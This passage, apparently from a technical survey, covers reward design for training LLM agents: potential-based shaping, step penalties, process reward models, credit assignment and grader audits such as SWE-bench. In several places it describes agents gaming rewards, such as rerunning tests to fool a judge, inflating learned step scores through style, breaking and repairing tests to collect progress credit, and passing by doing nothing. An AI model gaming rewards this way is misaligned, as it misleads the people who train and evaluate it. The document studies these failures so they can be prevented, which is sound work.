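The repeated lookup earns nothing because it leaves the potential unchanged. More generally, a loop that returns to the same state after k steps earns (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero without discounting and slightly negative with discounting if the potential is positive. In Klassen's bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each step forward and falls by 3 with each step back, so the bonuses cancel and riding back and forth has a total reward of −2, as it did without them.

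Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, is safe in every environment. A lookup bonus might do no harm in a particular shop, but the designer would have to show that from the shop's details.

The theorem holds even if the potential is a poor guide. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes using a language model's progress score as the potential. In a three-state test problem, the best policy stayed the same even with a misleading potential up to 20 times as large as the real reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses this tolerance to save money. A small, error-prone model compares pairs of images from simulated robot tasks, and its preferences determine the potential. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential below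 0.9 because reaching the goal earns 1 and the potential is subtracted at the last step. If the potential were above 1, the reward for that step would be negative even though the task was completed.

A bad potential can still make learning slow. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that keep a running estimate of each action's value, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. If the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A training run may therefore end long before the agent finds the best policy, even though potential-based shaping leaves that policy unchanged.

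### Why group-relative training cancels the shaping

The attempts in a group all start from the same state. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every total, so the advantages don't change. Eight failed exchanges still get the same score, however far each got, and the agent learns nothing from them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a converse for discounted rewards. If a change to the reward shifts the total of every possible attempt by the same constant, it must be potential-based shaping, apart from changes to steps that can never occur. When a designer adds step rewards into one total per attempt, they therefore have the theorem's guarantee only if they don't affect how attempts compare, in which case adding them changes nothing.

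Implementation errors can hide this. If the code computes the shaping with γ = 0.99 but adds up the rewards without discounting, the terms no longer cancel, and the agent loses 1% of the potential of every intermediate state it visits. Part of shaping's apparent effect is then a penalty for spending time in promising states.

Leaving the potential at its last value when an attempt ends would also give failed attempts different rewards, because those that got further would keep some credit. But that credit is a bonus for stopping in a high-potential state. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which reports that dense rewards for prediction made agents collapse under GRPO, explains why giving such a bonus a small weight may not make it safe. If one of eight failed attempts scores 0.01 more than the others, its score is 0.00875 above the group mean. The original GRPO divides that difference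 by the standard deviation, about 0.0033, so the attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as if it had scored a whole point more.

Shaping can help only if training credits individual steps. Crediting each step with its own reward in the table usefully separates the lookups, which get +0.1, from the premature exchange, which gets −0.3. But an agent trained this way maximises immediate gains in potential, so any error in the potential directly affects its behaviour. Crediting each step with all the rewards that follow it keeps the guarantee, but the remaining shaping from state s always adds up to −Φ(s), so later steps look worse merely because the agent had already made progress. Training then has to compare steps taken from similar states.

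*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, proves a version of the theorem for attempts of limited length. In its experiments, though, it sets every potential to zero and rewards only the quality of the final result.

### Penalising bad moves

In *RLVP: Penalize the Path, Reward the Outcome*, Li and Shi (2026) argue that designers have been rewarding the wrong kind of step. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls for customers. On these calls, a program can easily detect that an agent has called outside business hours or skipped a required identity check, but it can rarely detect that a conversation is getting closer to a refund. Li and Shi call such environments "asymmetric verifiers" because they detect bad moves more reliably than progress.

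The method, RLVP, keeps the outcome reward and adds a rule engine, a program that examines each action and the state before it. A forbidden action gets a penalty of −λ, and an action that meets an outstanding requirement gets a credit of +β. Both apply to the text of that action. RLVP also normalises the outcome and step scores separately before combining them, so that neither dominates. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations, reports an example of this imbalance. When it added a goal score with a variance of 4.0 to a turn-by-turn score with a variance of about 0.3, the turn-by-turn score contributed less than 10% of the final signal.

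Li and Shi explain when a step score helps with a formula for the spread of rewards within a group. If O is the outcome score, P the step score and β its weight, the reward is R = O + βP and

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(P) + 2β Cov(O, P).

When all attempts fail or all succeed, O is constant, so the first and last terms vanish and only β²Var(P) remains. Suppose eight attempts at the exchange all fail, and two of them wrote to the database without the customer's consent, at a penalty of 0.2 each. The average is −0.05, so the two violators get an advantage of −0.15 and the other six get +0.05. With outcome scores alone, all eight would get zero. However, the formula doesn't show whether the signal is useful, because adding a random number to each score would also create variance.

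The paper gives four design rules for penalties:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies. In the shop, getting consent before a write would earn a credit, but asking twice would not earn a second one.
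4. Make sure the agent sometimes complies early in training, and use rules it cannot game. Li and Shi add a few scripted demonstrations of compliance.

They tested the last rule by replacing the rule engine with a judge that was a copy of the agent's own model. The judge caught every violation but also flagged about 6% of acceptable actions. Agents trained with the rules ended with 0.38 violations per episode, compared with about 0.94 for those trained with the judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes another way to fool a judge. An agent that should fix and retest several times can instead rerun the same test command. The remedy was a set of fixed checks for such habits that give −1 or 0, so the agent cannot earn reward from them.

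A penalty alone leads to what Li and Shi call the inaction trap. If the only reward is −0.2 for an unauthorised write, the highest possible score is zero, and an agent can get it by doing nothing. Adding an outcome reward does not always remove the trap. Suppose 2% of the agent's exchanges succeed and half of all its exchanges break the consent rule. Acting then earns 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 on average, which is worse than doing nothing. The third and fourth rules are needed because the agent must have some compliant attempts to learn from.

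In a theorem-proving experiment, an agent that received only penalties for failed proof steps saw its success rate fall to almost zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress prevented this collapse in one of three runs. With signals that included no penalty, no run collapsed.

The main test on realistic tasks used Terminal-Bench and a 4-billion-parameter model, with five runs of each method. The penalties applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree.

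| | Outcome and penalties | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not reduce violations by becoming passive. The difference in success rate is within the variation between runs. But both agents failed almost nine times in ten, so the experiment cannot show how penalties would affect the success rate of an agent that usually succeeds, as Li and Shi acknowledge.

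A penalty of this kind changes the best policy, as intended. If an agent can complete a task with or without deleting someone's files, the outcome reward may be the same for both attempts, even though the people who set the task don't consider them equal. The penalty accounts for a part of the intended outcome that the grader missed.

The same defence does not cover the credit for progress. Li and Shi call this credit a "potential", but it is a bonus, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not apply to it. Their examples include rewarding a rise in the share of tests passed. If there is no penalty when that share falls, an agent could break a test and repair it to collect the reward again. To prevent this, the designer has to choose a measure of progress that is hard to exploit.

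### The case for paying only for the outcome

Many researchers avoid these problems by giving no step rewards. Zhao and colleagues, who trained their customer-service agents this way, say that others had rewarded correct formats, matching tool and parameter names, and the share of tool calls that succeed. Each of these rewards favours the approach the designer had in mind. An outcome reward gives the same score to any conversation and any order of tool calls that produces the right result, and an agent cannot earn it through correct syntax alone. It also takes less work to specify. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate step rewards require expertise in the task and careful annotation.

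Li and Shi's results on τ-bench's airline tasks support this view. Over 20 rounds of training, the outcome-only reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50. With added rules from the airline's policy, such as not modifying a basic-economy booking, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.35. General rules such as "confirm before calling" did even worse, because the agent learned to avoid the risky calls. The rules could check whether a change was allowed, but the hard part was working out which allowed change the customer wanted.

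The outcome-only approach works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. Zhao and colleagues first trained their models to imitate about 2,000 example attempts. Where successes are rare, step rewards can prevent a lot of wasted work. Li and Shi tested a chain of file operations that the untrained model completed about 8% of the time. They found that 65% of outcome-only updates came from groups with no signal, compared with 8% when they added rule-based step scores. In theorem proving, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds with credit for progress and 7.0 without it. Both versions ended at the same level in the runs that finished, so the gain was in speed and stability.

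Rewarding partial progress doesn't help if no attempt makes any. On SWE-bench, Li and Shi considered rewarding the share of hidden tests passed. Two-thirds of the 48 tasks they examined had only one failing test, so there was no partial progress to reward. On the others, a 30-billion-parameter model passed none of the tests in 156 attempts. They suggest running a few attempts before training and measuring how much the step scores vary within a group, which would have exposed this problem.

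The other argument for step rewards is that they can enforce rules of conduct. Li and Shi overstate it when they write that outcome rewards cannot express such rules, because a task-level grader that reads the whole transcript can fail any attempt that broke one. If eight attempts all complete the exchange but two lacked the customer's consent, the six compliant attempts get an advantage of +0.25 and the other two get −0.75. However, this score doesn't show which action broke the rule, and it gives no signal when all eight attempts fail. A penalty on the action itself identifies the violation and gives a signal even when every attempt fails, so it is most useful early in training or on tasks the agent rarely completes. Once the agent succeeds often, failing the whole attempt is a simpler way to enforce the rule, and the agent cannot avoid the penalty by doing nothing as long as doing nothing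 also fails the task.

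## Which steps can be judged, and how credit is divided among them

Progress is harder to detect than a forbidden action because the value of a permitted step depends on the goal, what the agent already knows and what it does next. For example, searching the catalogue for thermostats helps Yusuf Rossi only if the agent does it before submitting the exchange, because the shop allows only one exchange per order.

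### What makes a step checkable

To score a step, a grader needs to know the state before it and which actions from that state lead towards the intended outcome. Even people need a lot of help with this. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at tool-use tasks, a quarter of them from τ²-bench. They gave a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a mistake, they also gave −1 to every step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

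The annotators could consult official solutions, as well as labels suggested by three leading models. Two annotators working separately agreed on 89.1% of steps, but the models' labels matched the final human ones on only 67 to 72%. The 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested assigned positive labels too often and had trouble distinguishing exploratory steps from mistakes.

The labels also show that 47% of the steps in failed τ²-bench attempts were correct, but a task-level reward gives these steps the same score as the mistakes.

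### Solvers, further attempts and learned scorers

People cannot label every step of a training run, so designers need an automatic source of scores. The most reliable is an exact solver, a program that computes the best actions from any state the agent reaches. A step is then scored by whether the agent chose one of those actions. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed their solvers for three puzzle games and found that they took 98 milliseconds per step for Sokoban and less than half a millisecond for Sudoku and Minesweeper. A solver can still score a good move too low, for example if it computes only the shortest solution and the agent takes a longer route that also works. The main difficulty is that few office tasks have a solver.

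Another method is to restart the agent several times from the state after a step and count how often it succeeds. If three of eight continuations succeed, the state's estimated value is 0.375, and the step's score is that value minus the estimated value of the state before the step. For a 50-step attempt, running eight continuations after every step adds about 9,800 steps of computation. The environment must also be able to return to any earlier state, which is easy for a copied database but not for a phone call.

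The estimates are noisy as well. If the true chance of success is 50%, eight continuations give an estimate with a standard error of 18 percentage points, too coarse to detect a step that raises the chance to 60%. If the true chance is 2%, all eight continuations fail 85% of the time. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra computation by estimating step scores from attempts the agent has already made. The results of those attempts also depend on later actions, the environment and the attempt's length, so the method gives a step score less weight when most of the variation comes from what happened after the step.

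A learned step-scoring model, often called a process reward model, predicts a step's quality directly. Developers train it on human labels or on how often continuations from a step succeed. Once trained, it needs only one model call per step. However, it can misjudge steps in unfamiliar problems, and an agent can learn to write steps that the model overrates.

### Confidence in the right answer

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores steps without extra attempts or a trained scorer. Its agents answer hard questions by searching a collection of documents. A frozen copy of the untrained model reads the transcript up to each tool call, and the method records the probability that model assigns to the correct answer. Useful evidence should raise that probability.

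Let ℓ be the average log-probability of the pieces of text in the correct answer. It is never above zero, so d = −ℓ + 0.1 measures the remaining gap, with the 0.1 keeping d positive. A tool call that changes the gap from d to d′ scores

log(d / d′).

Suppose the gap starts at 5.1. A search that halves it to 2.55 scores log 2 = 0.69. Repeating the search leaves the gap unchanged and scores 0. Opening the decisive page reduces the gap to 0.3 and scores log(2.55/0.3) = 2.14. The total is 2.83, which equals log(5.1/0.3). Because the total depends only on the first and last gaps, the agent cannot increase it with redundant searches.

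The intermediate terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, but the final value does not return to zero. A failed attempt that found good evidence therefore keeps its credit, and training can still update the agent when every attempt in a group fails. In practice, Tao and colleagues average each call's score with those of the next two calls, because a search may become useful only when the agent opens one of the results. They then add the averaged score to the usual advantage for a correct final answer. With this averaging, the intermediate terms no longer cancel exactly.

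On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after outcome-only GRPO and 35.6% with TRACE. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. With the largest step-score weight tested, the smaller model scored only 31.1%, and with the longest averaging window it scored 28.9%, below outcome-only training. These comparisons used single training runs.

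The scores can be wrong because the predictability of the right answer is only a proxy for progress. A page that mentions the answer in an unrelated context may raise the answer's probability, and useful work such as ruling out a wrong candidate may fail to raise it. The method also needs a short answer known in advance. Tao and colleagues consider it unclear whether the method would work for coding, where the output may be a patch to several files.

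| Source of step scores | What it needs | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | A program that can solve the task from any state | Writing the solver | No credit for good moves the solver does not prefer |
| Further attempts | An environment that can return to earlier states | Many extra steps | Noise, and no signal when every continuation fails |
| Learned scorer | Labelled steps or finished continuations | Training data, then a model call per step | Overrating flawed steps |
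| Reference model's confidence | A short answer known in advance | Extra model passes over each attempt | Credit for text that makes the answer likelier without supporting it |

### Scoring every move with a solver

Yuan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that accurate step scores help. Their rule gives an action +1 if it is one of the solver's preferred actions, 0 if it is legal but not preferred, and −1 if it is illegal or unreadable. What counts as preferred depends on the game:

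- In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search finds the shortest solutions, and the first move of any of them gets +1.
- In Sudoku, a correct digit gets +1 if it goes in one of the most constrained cells and 0 if it goes elsewhere. A wrong digit gets −1.
- In Minesweeper, the solver calculates each cell's chance of hiding a mine from the visible board alone. Revealing a certainly safe cell or flagging a certain mine gets +1. If neither is possible, the least risky guess does.

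At each position the agent proposes four actions, and training compares each action's score with the average of the four. If the scores are +1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is zero, so training reinforces the first action and discourages the last. The program then plays one of the highest-scoring actions and repeats the process from the new position. There is no separate reward for winning.

The table gives the percentage of games that a 4-billion-parameter model won. VinePPO, the method based on further attempts, ran three continuations from each state.

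| Game | Untrained | Outcome-only GRPO | Further attempts | Solver scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 28.4 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 32.6 |

The untrained model solved no Sudoku puzzles, so its continuations probably failed too and gave VinePPO almost nothing to learn from.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the step scores. GRPO and the solver method generated equal numbers of responses at the first decision of each update, but Yuan and colleagues did not match the total compute. The solver also chose which action to play, which steered the agent into better positions. A simpler version without the four-way comparison or the steering still won 22.6% of Sokoban games, so most of the improvement there seems to come from the scores. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether imitating the solver's moves would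 have worked as well.

Label accuracy mattered a great deal. Swapping the +1 and 0 labels for a random 20% of legal Sokoban moves cut success from 28.4% to 14.6%, and swapping 40% cut it to 16.8%. The difference between 14.6% and 16.8% is small enough to be noise, but both are much closer to the outcome-only result than to the result with clean labels.

Yuan and colleagues then tried the method on τ²-bench, with an expert language model in place of the solver. The expert had access to the customer's full scenario, the grading criteria and the reference actions, all hidden from the agent. At each state, the expert proposed three actions. The agent's tool call got +1 if it exactly matched one of these, and a second model compared the wording of messages. In the Rossi exchange, the expert might propose finding the customer by email or by name and postcode, so either lookup could earn credit,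 but a sensible lookup missing from the three proposals would get 0.

| Tasks not used for training | Untrained | Outcome-only GRPO | Expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (23 tasks) | 26.1% | 34.8% | 46.4% |
| Retail (53 tasks) | 41.5% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| Telecom (114 tasks, no training in this area) | 20.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% |

These gains are encouraging for office work, but they partly come from what a well-informed expert taught an 8-billion-parameter model. The trained agent was also less consistent on telecom, where it solved 4.4% of tasks in all three trials, compared with 7.0% for the untrained agent.

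### The steps a database check misses

The expert could judge lookups because it had the answer key, but a grader that only compares databases cannot judge them. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this limitation as k/C, where C is the number of steps a task requires and k is the number of those steps whose correctness the grader reveals individually.

A successful attempt at a τ²-bench retail task needs a chain of five to eight tool calls. The researchers measured how much closer each call brought the database to its correct final state. In 98% of attempts, all the measured progress came from the final write to the database. The grader therefore registers progress at only one of the five to eight necessary steps, or about 12 to 20% of them.

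A score based on database changes gives zero for looking up either the right order or the wrong one, because lookups don't change the database. But the agent needs the order and product numbers from lookups to submit the exchange. In a sample of successful attempts, 72 of the 76 identifiers used in the final writes did not appear in the customer's instructions.

Checking the database more often helps only a little. In the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, the grader checks the stored data after every turn, but this reveals only about two of the five or six necessary steps. Without an answer key or a judge for the lookups, k/C cannot exceed the share of necessary steps that change the stored data.

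### Spreading credit or concentrating it

Zhou and colleagues tested whether training should direct credit to the steps where the grader detects progress. Suppose an attempt at the exchange has an advantage of +0.75. The credit could go to every step, to the step that changed the database, or to a random step:

| Step | Even | Concentrated | Shuffled (one example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
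| Retrieve the order | +0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Find the keyboard | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the thermostat | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Submit the exchange | +0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |

The shuffled version is a control that concentrates credit just as much but discards the information about which step changed the database. If that information is valuable, shuffling should make the results worse.

In each of five repetitions, an untrained 14-billion-parameter model produced one batch of attempts at retail tasks. The researchers then made a single training update from the same batch in each of several ways. They measured the share of required database changes the resulting agents made on held-out tasks:

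| Reward and division of credit | Required changes made |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward, even | 48.4% |
| Partial credit, even | 56.3% |
| Partial credit, concentrated | 51.0% |
| Partial credit, shuffled (four repetitions) | 51.3% |

Spreading credit evenly also led to a higher share of tasks being fully completed, 40.3% compared with 34.0% for concentrated credit. In the table's first result, partial credit did better than all-or-nothing scoring by 7.9 percentage points, and a version with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept nearly all of that advantage.

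The retail results alone are weak evidence that the location of the credit does not matter, because the 95% interval for the difference between shuffled and concentrated credit runs from −7 to +10 points, which is wider than the effect of concentrating it. The BFCL experiment, which used a smaller model and eight repetitions, is more precise. Compared with even spreading, task success was 3.6 points lower with concentrated credit and 3.4 points lower with shuffled credit.

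Spreading credit evenly in these tests also gives out more credit in total, because every step gets the full advantage. A limit on the size of each update largely offset this, and Zhou and colleagues later held the total constant in 20 repetitions with a model from the Llama family. Compared with spreading a fixed amount of credit over all turns, putting it on one step lowered success by 4.8 points, and putting it on the roughly three steps the grader exposed lowered success by 1.7 points. Dividing it among all the tool calls raised success by 1.0 point, which was within the margin of error. The harm shrank as the credit covered more of the necessary steps.

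These comparisons cover only one training update, which is their main limit. After that, each agent would generate its own attempts, and the early differences could grow or disappear. The finding that an all-or-nothing reward made the agent worse therefore may not hold over a whole training run. Li and Shi's airline agent, for example, improved steadily when trained on outcomes alone.

Progress scores can also be useful without concentrating credit. In a test with five repetitions, Zhou and colleagues gave each step credit for all the database progress made at or after it. This did about as well as spreading credit evenly, because the lookups come before the write and therefore share its credit.

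### When step scores pay

One study reports large gains from scoring individual steps and the other finds that moving credit to particular steps does harm, but they tested different things. In the puzzle study, the solvers judge every move, so k/C is 1, and each score adds information the outcome does not contain. In the retail experiment, the grader exposed only one step, so the credit was concentrated there and the necessary lookups got none.

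Zhou and colleagues also simulated tasks in which each necessary step counts only if all the earlier ones are right. Directing credit to the steps the grader exposed did worse than spreading credit evenly until about 80% of the chain was exposed, and did much better when every step was exposed. The break-even point was between 75% and 91% for chains of four to ten steps.

Dense step rewards therefore help when a grader can judge nearly every necessary step, though 80% is not a reliable threshold for real agents. When Zhou and colleagues supplied labels for correct lookups to a real 8-billion-parameter model, concentrating credit still did no better than spreading it evenly. The τ²-bench experiment with an expert had a better result, but it ran for 100 updates and compared alternative actions at the same state, and either difference could explain the improvement.

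For Rossi's exchange, a designer who has only a database check should spread the credit evenly. Scoring the lookups separately is worthwhile if the designer can also list acceptable lookups or use an expert with the answer key. The shuffled control is a good test of such a scheme, because if a gain remains after the scores are randomly reassigned, it did not come from identifying the right steps.

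### Learned scorers and a changed agent

A learned scorer gives every step a score, but the scores may be wrong. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports math training runs in which learned step scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed near zero. Changes in style accounted for 43% of the gain in reward. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public scorers on 4,687 chains of reasoning, using edits that should not have affected the scores. Two scorers were most sensitive to added steps and two to the position of steps.

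Training magnifies overestimates of a step's score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a standard result for training that penalizes moving away from the original model. The best policy multiplies each step's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the step's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If β is 0.1, overrating a flawed step by 0.3 multiplies its weight by e³, or about 20. A step that would otherwise have a 2% chance then has a 29% chance.

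A scorer can also become wrong because the agent has changed. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Let r be the scorer's estimate that an attempt will succeed from a given state, q₁ the true chance for the agent that produced the scorer's training data, and q₂ the true chance for the agent it now scores. Then

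r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first part is the scorer's own error, and the second comes from the change of agent. If the old agent would finish from this state 80% of the time and the new one 40%, a scorer that is perfectly accurate for the old agent will overestimate the new one's chance by 40 percentage points. Qiao and colleagues found such overestimates when they applied a scorer for visual mathematics problems to a weaker model, with larger ones on unfamiliar problems.

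The same problem may also occur in coding. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with SWE-RM, a model that scores finished attempts and was trained mainly on attempts by one Qwen model. SWE-RM trailed by 3.8 percentage points when choosing among attempts by another Qwen model and by 6.0 with attempts by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Two agents are too few to show that the change of model caused the wider gap.

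In their own method, a stronger model studies past attempts with known results and writes a rubric for each task. A judge then scores the first 40 steps of a new attempt against the rubric. When two attempts had different final test results, the judge ranked them correctly only 60.9% of the time. Even so, a model trained on these scores solved 51.6% of held-out coding tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on final test results. Its training run also used about half as many tokens, not counting those used for the earlier attempts and for writing the rubrics.

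### Tying step scores to a trusted outcome

Several methods give the outcome check priority and limit how a learned scorer is used. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the scorer only when every attempt in a group fails. If some attempts pass and others fail, it trains with ordinary GRPO. If all fail, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, and training compares that sum with the group average. A step that leads to good later steps can therefore earn credit even if its own score is low.

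A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 24.8% across six mathematics benchmarks with GRPO, 27.8% with VeriGate, and 21.7% with the same step scores but no gate. VeriGate raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 42.0% to 43.6%. When Agrawal and colleagues instead multiplied the step scores into a single reward and dropped the outcome check, the smaller model's average fell to 10.0%.

The gate prevents the scorer from overriding a useful outcome signal, but it relies on the scorer for the hardest problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scorer's scores matched correctness much less well on harder problem sets. Comparing sums within a group removes any inflation that affects all steps equally, but not the incentive to add unnecessary steps. If every step scores 0.5, the first step gets 2 in a four-step solution and 4 in an eight-step one. The main scorer in these experiments is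 from the Qwen2.5-Math family, which *EST-PRM* found to be especially sensitive to added steps.

Capping a step's credit can address a different problem, a step that makes progress but breaks a rule. In *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a model judge labels several aspects of each step, while programs check for execution errors and repeated failures. If the step violates a requirement or fails to run, the method caps its credit, however much progress it made. Submitting the correct exchange without Rossi's consent would then earn little credit. The method adds these step credits to GRPO's advantage for the outcome.

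*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) retrains the scorer alongside the agent, which should help the scorer keep up as the agent changes. The scorer judges each step three times, each time as +1 or −1. The step's reward is the average judgment plus the outcome, which is also +1 or −1. The scorer's reward for each judgment is that judgment's value multiplied by the step's reward, so the scorer learns to agree with the combined signal.

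With a fixed scorer, an agent that operates a computer completed 48.3% of its tasks. Retraining the scorer raised this to 49.6% and raised the scorer's accuracy on individual steps from 86.0% to 88.7%. In a text-based household game, retraining raised the agent's success rate from 51.1% to 55.6% and the scorer's accuracy from 47.0% to 52.4%.

However, the formula ties the scorer closely to the outcome. Suppose two of the three judgments of a step in a failed attempt are favourable. The three judgments average 1/3, so the step's reward is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. The two favourable judgments each earn −2/3 and the unfavourable one earns +2/3, which trains the scorer to rate the step as bad. Yet the step may have been a correct lookup, since nearly half the steps in failed τ²-bench attempts were correct. In that case, the scorer learns to penalise a correct step because the attempt failed, as an outcome-only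 reward does.

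## Testing a reward from end to end before relying on it

Most of these step-scoring methods depend on a check of the final outcome, so a fault in that check also affects the step scores. A builder can find many faults before training by running the grader on attempts whose correct score is already known. The table lists seven tests, starting with those that take the least work.

| Test | Faults it can find | What it cannot rule out |
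|---|---|---|
| The untouched start fails and the reference solution passes | Broken environments, empty checks, wrong answer keys | Wrong scores for every other attempt |
| An agent that does nothing fails | Tasks whose correct result is the starting state | Credit for doing very little |
| Other correct solutions pass | Checks tied to one way of doing the task | Rejection of solutions nobody tried |
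| Near-misses and known shortcuts fail | Missing checks | Shortcuts nobody has found |
| Repeated grading agrees | Unstable tests and judges | Errors that repeat every time |
| A person solves the task from the instruction alone | Missing or misleading requirements | Tests that pass incomplete work |
| A short training run improves a separate measure | Errors the agent can learn to exploit | Exploits that need more training or a stronger agent |

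### The starting state, the reference solution and the idle agent

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team tests the grading script for every coding task it builds. The team's pipeline takes a finished change from a public repository and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. The script has to fail when the pipeline adds only the tests to the old code, and pass when it adds the fix as well. If either result is wrong, an agent repairs the script and tries again.

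The test is also worth running on a published benchmark, because a reference solution that worked for its author may not work on the builder's machines. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), whose system *Veritas* writes graders automatically, set up 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. The reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of them and got no verdict on another 10. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to their set-up, not the benchmark, but training in that set-up would still have penalised correct work.

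Graders written by a model need this test most. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that worked, the graders Veritas wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to write extra tests to catch wrong patches. Of the tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% failed on the correct patch because of mistakes such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour.

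Passing the first test shows little by itself. The simple first draft of the grader for Yusuf Rossi's exchange would pass, even though it accepts an exchange of only the keyboard.

Running an idle agent through the whole system tests more than grading the starting data does, because it also covers the empty conversation, the timeouts and the code that combines the scores. Any of these may award credit by default. The fault that let a do-nothing agent pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks persisted in τ²-bench. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 airline and banking tasks and found 24 whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. On 23 of these, the grader required nothing in the agent's messages either, so an empty attempt got full marks.

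### Other correct solutions

The easiest alternative solutions to produce are small variations on the reference, such as adding a harmless extra lookup. None of the checks for the 146 τ²-bench tasks rejected such a variant, but this is weak evidence because an extra lookup cannot change the result of a database comparison. A better test uses independently written solutions or, for a model judge, the same answer in different words. One judge grades all 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and Zhang and colleagues found that it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 of them.

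Coding tasks allow the widest range of solutions, and OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks in 2026 partly to see whether their tests accepted that range. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 1,699 candidates. Three experts had reviewed each candidate to screen out unfair tests and vague instructions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the new audit. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the instruction in 59.4% of these tasks:

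- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They required a particular implementation and so rejected other working solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for behaviour that the instruction did not ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The task is to make pylint's diagrams use the type hints in the code. The developer who originally made this change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, although the name isn't in the instruction. A solution that handles type hints correctly but has no function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

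One task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that check more than its instruction asks for. The task involves a function that finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The instruction describes a single bug, in which the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. But the original change fixed three issues, and the tests cover all of them. Models often fixed the bug in the instruction but failed the tests for the other two issues.

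The reference solution passes in both cases, so the first test on the list finds neither fault. A narrow test can also reinforce irrelevant details during training. Suppose all eight attempts at the pylint task handle type hints correctly, but only one names its function `get_annotation`, the name the test expects. That attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125, so the update pushes the model toward using that name.

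OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. Unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the sample contains more of them than a random one would, and the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage corresponds to 82 tasks. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82/500, or 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, but the audit is not enough to determine by how much. The selection also makes the audit likely to miss tests that are too easy to pass, because a model would appear to solve those tasks consistently.

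### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's second audit, in July 2026, covered SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer coding tasks. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, agents explored each task's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task.

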